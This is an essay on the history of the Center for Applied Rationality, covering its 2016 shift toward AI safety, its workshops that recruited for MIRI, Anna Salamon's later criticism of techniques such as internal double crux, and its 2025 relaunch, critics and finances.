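Salamon announced the change on 3 December 2016, in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*. CFAR would try to improve individual and collective thinking among the fairly small group of people working on existential risk, with a particular focus on AI safety. She thought poor collective reasoning was holding AI safety back more than any shortage of people who said they supported it. She hoped to reach AI researchers and graduate students, effective altruists choosing a career, and "rationality geeks" who wanted to understand how thinking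 works.

Salamon's slogan was "Brier-boosting, not Signal-boosting", meaning that the aim was to help people judge for themselves rather than to spread a message. A reader pointed out that better forecasters have lower Brier scores, so raising a score is undesirable.

In practice the change was smaller than it sounds. MIRI had already paid CFAR to run the summer programme for mathematicians, and the general workshops carried on, partly because CFAR needed the revenue. Salamon also struggled to state the new mission. When Stephanie Zolayvar (2016) posted a one-sentence summary for people to agree or disagree with, in *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission*, Salamon replied that the aim ought to be "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", and that she hadn't worked out how to put it clearly. She seems to have meant that people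 who study thinking only to reach a conclusion about AI will study it badly.

Several people who shared Salamon's worry about AI still wanted CFAR to stay cause-neutral. In CFAR's follow-up on 12 December, she promised that students would get all the information they would want, even if the staff thought it misleading, and would meet good thinkers on any side. She also said CFAR should not use any method that would work less well if people knew about it. She admitted that she had handled things badly with Galef and Smith, who had joined in 2012 to build a cause-neutral organisation. She blamed poor planning, like promising a friend a project by Tuesday and not finishing it.

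One donor expected to stop giving, arguing that staff who worked and socialised almost entirely with people who put AI risk first would be tempted to find and teach only the methods of reasoning that supported that view. They would also struggle to notice they were doing this, because AI risk has no measure they could check, as people working on global warming can check the average temperature. A supporter of the change answered that people can plan together more easily when they know everyone around them is committed to the same cause. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the objection, and six years later Salamon described something very like what the donor had feared.

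### Recruiting for MIRI

From 2018 to 2020 CFAR ran workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists, partly to help MIRI recruit. Someone who worked on them, commenting on CFAR's 2025 relaunch announcement, called them part of an extended job interview and said this had been clear on the website. Participants and staff spent the workshop assessing each other. About a quarter of the content was Circling, a practice in which people talk about how they are experiencing one another in the moment. An instructor might spend days talking personally with someone and then attend a meeting where staff quickly ruled that person out. The staff discussed this tension at the time, and the commenter thought they had mostly handled it well.

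MIRI kept some of its research private in those years, so Salamon couldn't show visitors the work and instead tried to show them how well she and her colleagues thought. In *Comment reply* (2022), she recalled that this had stopped her asking ignorant questions about neural networks. She had often withheld opinions that went against MIRI's and might look foolish, and had chosen classes partly because they would make the staff seem competent. At the time she told herself she was giving people true evidence about MIRI. Looking back, she thought she had started from wanting their trust and reasoned backwards. This failed her own 2016 test, because a class chosen to impress people works less well once they know why it was chosen.

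### Would it have happened anyway?

CFAR counts about 1,900 attendances at its longer programmes, including repeat visits by the same people. Some alumni went to work at MIRI, and others helped to found the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI and other catastrophic risks. CFAR (2025) credits itself with a "significant role" in forming the AI safety community. On its page on Manifund, a site for funding projects, CFAR makes the more careful claim that the community already existed but the workshops prompted many people to move to the Bay Area or take up AI safety work.

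The attendance figure measures only reach, but a commenter in 2016 linked CFAR to a specific result through the Future of Life Institute. Elon Musk had pledged $10 million to AI safety after the institute brought him together with leading AI researchers at a conference. The commenter wrote that the institute could hold that conference because its leaders had attended CFAR and many of its volunteers had drawn inspiration from it.

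Musk's pledge was about twelve times what CFAR spent in 2014. If a dollar for AI safety is worth the same as a dollar spent by CFAR, CFAR would have justified its spending that year by making the pledge only 8 percentage points more likely. But nobody has estimated how much more likely CFAR made it, and the effect could be close to zero, because people who want to found an institute for existential risk are the kind of people who would go to a CFAR workshop, and they might have met their volunteers somewhere else.

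The small size of the field counts in CFAR's favour. Salamon estimated that when she joined in 2008, perhaps twenty people worldwide worked on existential risk from AI, and their hours added up to about five full-time jobs. The field had presumably grown by 2012, but while it was still small, a handful of recruits who would otherwise have done something else could make a real difference to it.

Most of CFAR's donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people worried about AI, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they expected it to help in some other way. Some of these donors may have known the recruits personally, which gives their opinion of CFAR some weight. But a donor who meets an impressive alumnus at MIRI can't tell what that person would have done without the workshop. The donations also gave CFAR a reason to keep recruiting, whether or not that was the best use of its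 classes.

CFAR could have learned more by following the careers of people it had accepted who then cancelled. They would have resembled the participants in interests and ability, though not perfectly, because their reasons for cancelling may have set them apart. Without such a comparison, the case rests on the alumni's own accounts of what changed their lives.

Some of those accounts are gloomy. An alumnus of a 2011 minicamp wrote in 2016 of having looked forward to rationalist tycoons, mayors and Olympians, whose success would attract more money and talent. Five years on, the alumnus saw some reasonably happy families, an annual holiday party and a couple of research institutes whose success nobody could verify until it was too late. Another reader thought this left out the start-ups and the many effective altruists who had benefited from CFAR while working on other causes.

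### Why CFAR "got less far"

In 2022, Salamon judged that CFAR "got less far" than one might have hoped in developing an art of rationality that helps with problems like AI risk. She called her explanation for this guesswork and spoke only for herself.

Her main complaint was about feedback. CFAR kept a class if the staff found it convincing, the students liked it, and it seemed to change them in ways the staff approved of. The decision too seldom depended on whether the class had helped anybody with a hard problem outside the workshop. Yudkowsky had seen this danger early and had advised that a teacher of rationality should have another serious occupation, and should never get more respect for the teaching than for the other work.

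Checking a technique against real work is slow, and it doesn't make a class more exciting. An instructor who skips the check can produce popular material faster. Colleagues and students then give that instructor more attention, and the careful approach disappears without anybody deciding to drop it. Salamon had once hoped that the participants' own goals would provide the tests, because they wanted so many different things. But people who want a better career or relationship often judge their progress by whether they have persuaded somebody of something, sometimes themselves. She came to prefer tests like mathematics, programming or woodwork.

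AI safety should have been an outside problem against which CFAR could test its techniques, but it might take many years to learn whether a technique had helped anyone make AI safer. But CFAR could tell almost at once whether a technique had made people want a job in AI safety, and whether they were inclined to defer to MIRI.

In the programmes that supported MIRI's research, though, staff could sometimes see whether people made progress. CFAR came to value Focusing partly because it had helped with research. Focusing is the psychologist Eugene Gendlin's method of attending to a vague sense that something is off until you can put it into words. Salamon later gave the example of the programmer Edward Kmett, who used it to make a small breakthrough on a problem that had held him up for a while.

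Salamon also thought that people who alter how their own minds work may damage the abilities they need to judge the change. Several adults had told her that they decided as children never to get angry, to avoid becoming like an angry parent. Someone who has learned not to feel anger has lost one way of noticing that the decision was a mistake.

### Internal double crux

Her main example was internal double crux, a technique she had invented. In double crux, two people who disagree look for a belief that would change both their minds if it turned out to be wrong. In the internal version, one person does this with their own conflicting views. Salamon put many people through a 90-minute exercise on whether AI risk is real.

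Someone using this technique might find the arguments for AI risk sound and yet not expect anything bad to happen. They would go over the arguments and ask themselves why they didn't feel true. Perhaps "AI" seemed like just a word, with nothing definite behind it. They would answer that doubt, look for the next one, and continue until they reached a view they could hold without reservation. The hope was that this view would draw on both their explicit reasoning and their gut expectations, and so be more accurate than either alone.

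Salamon had noticed that mathematicians do something similar with textbooks. When they have checked and accepted a proof but still can't see why the theorem has to be true, they question themselves until they can. By then, the proof has already shown that the theorem is true. Nobody has a proof about AI risk, and the same exercise can make a mistaken conclusion feel as obvious as a correct one.

She gave the technique a prominent place in AI Risk for Computer Scientists and the MIRI summer fellows programme, largely because it often seemed to persuade people to take AI risk seriously. Someone she called Bob tried it with her after burning out badly while working on AI safety, and happily reported that the burnout no longer worried him much. He went back to AI safety work and burned out badly again about a year later. Bob probably had good reason to be reluctant, and the exercise had helped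 him argue himself out of it.

The story alone doesn't prove much. Bob might have gone back anyway, and although Salamon had several similar stories, she didn't say how many people did the exercise and were fine. Her point about how CFAR chose its techniques is stronger, because it would hold even if Bob had done well. One exercise might convince 60% of people whether the argument is good or bad, while another convinces 50% when the argument is good and 10% when it is bad. An instructor who judges exercises by how many people they convince will keep the first, though only the second helps people tell good arguments from bad ones.

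Salamon had wanted to help people think rather than persuade them, and often said so. In comments on the 2025 fundraiser, she wrote that she still liked Focusing but not internal double crux.

### The replies

Some readers thought Salamon was too hard on CFAR. One, who had seen its European workshops, said that it "actually got quite far" and worried that people would remember her post as the story of how CFAR failed. This reader admired the workshops' balance, which is harder to achieve than it looks. For example, someone who underestimates how long projects take, but also cares too little about distant rewards, may start about the right number of projects because the two faults partly cancel. A course that cured only the first fault would leave that person starting too few.

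Salamon agreed that CFAR had done some real good, including fostering friendships, developing several useful classes such as goal factoring, and running workshops after which people often seemed more awake to their own choices, strongly for about four days and more weakly for several months. She also guessed that CFAR had helped effective altruists keep caring about true beliefs while their movement grew quickly, though she wasn't certain that its influence had been good. Most of these benefits are only distantly related to reducing existential risk.

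Another reader argued that the task was so ambitious that CFAR was very likely to fail in some way. There may have been few suitable people to find, and nobody knew how to recognise them. The training might also take ten years to produce results. That delay would explain why CFAR had so little to show in 2022. The people who came to the first workshops have now had fourteen years, so they could be asked whether the benefits came later.

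### A second attempt

CFAR went quiet after 2020, apart from a few events such as four free workshops in the Czech Republic in 2022. In September 2025 it announced two pilot workshops, one in California that November and one near Austin, Texas, in January 2026. It asked people to call it "A Center for Applied Rationality", because it no longer wanted to look like the only one. About two thirds of the workshop material was classic CFAR. The instructors were all very part-time. Salamon thought this was healthier for them and would probably make it easier to close CFAR if it wasn't working.

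CFAR's mission no longer starts from AI risk. Salamon wrote in December that CFAR was not working backwards from a wish to recruit people to AI safety or influence AI policy. Her own motives were more complicated, and she promised to explain them in another post in about a day. LessWrong's listing for the rest of that year doesn't include one. She said that she had spent the old workshops frightened about AI, "in an emergency", and had paid most attention to participants who might do good safety work, donate, or spread CFAR's ideas. She had been too tired to take much interest in what the other participants knew.

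She saw encouraging signs in November. Participants' favourite activity was an afternoon of "Questing", in which they took turns working on anything they liked while a partner helped. Similar sessions had once left many people feeling hurried or attacked, but this one felt friendly. Her evidence was still mostly what participants enjoyed, the kind she had warned about in 2022. Such evidence suits the new CFAR better than the old, though, because CFAR now asks people to judge the workshops by what they can see in their own lives and doesn't promise a distant effect on AI.

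CFAR still lacks an outside test of its work. In the relaunch announcement, Salamon wrote admiringly of people at the Burning Man festival who have to repair complicated electronics in the desert without spare parts and find out right away whether their ideas work. She asked readers how a CFAR workshop could include something similar.

### A former colleague's warning

Duncan Sabien, a former curriculum director who wrote CFAR's handbook and left in 2019, advised people not to attend the new workshops. He said some staff had agendas, often undisclosed, that could put a participant's interests second, third or lower. He thought the old workshops had not been careful enough, and he didn't trust some of the people running the new ones to look after participants in a vulnerable state. He had not dealt with CFAR since leaving and did not confidently predict what the new workshops would be like.

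Salamon denied that she had neglected a duty of care. She said that when she had an agenda, such as recruiting for AI safety, she had generally told the participant. She admitted instead that CFAR had encouraged people to fall in with a group's way of thinking and had claimed more authority than it deserved. She also said she had harmed some people, mostly not participants in the ordinary workshops, by trying to reason with parts of their minds that weren't ready for outside pressure. She suspected that others had suffered subtle damage that neither they nor CFAR could easily see. The person who had worked on AI Risk for Computer Scientists knew of no participant whom the staff had exploited or treated badly.

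Sabien gave few details and said he was being as specific as he could. Another commenter replied that without particular incidents nobody could check the accusation or answer it. That objection is fair, but the good experiences of most participants don't refute Sabien either, because he said the problems had not seemed to affect at least 95% of them. Five percent of 1,900 attendances would be 95, and CFAR could have had that many bad cases and still received excellent average ratings.

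Readers also asked about psychosis. Salamon knew of two full-blown manic or psychotic episodes during or soon after a workshop, among about 1,800 participants, and a third in someone who had signed up but not yet attended. In one of the first two cases, the person had taken cannabis supplied by another participant. The numbers are too small to show whether the workshops add to the risk, and there may have been cases she never heard about. CFAR now advises people with a history of mania or psychosis not to attend, or at least to talk to a psychiatrist first.

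### Paying for it

CFAR had expected to roughly break even with its new fees, which ranged from $2,000 to $5,000 depending on income, but the November workshop lost about $28,400. CFAR planned four workshops for 2026 and expected to lose about $130,600 on them, which is four times the November loss plus $17,000, presumably for the venue in Austin. Including administration, work on new classes and the upkeep of its own venue on the Californian coast, it faced a net cost of roughly $250,000 to $280,000 for the year and had $129,000 to cover it.

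The fundraiser had a basic target of $125,000, just about enough to fill the gap, and a higher target of $200,000. Salamon later reported on Manifund that CFAR "fell short" of its goal, but she didn't give the total or say which target she meant. CFAR held the January workshop but scheduled no others before one in the San Francisco Bay Area from 30 September to 4 October 2026.

Recruiting for AI safety had paid for much of the old CFAR, and Salamon didn't know whether the new one could operate without that money. She said that if it couldn't, she would close CFAR rather than go back to recruiting.
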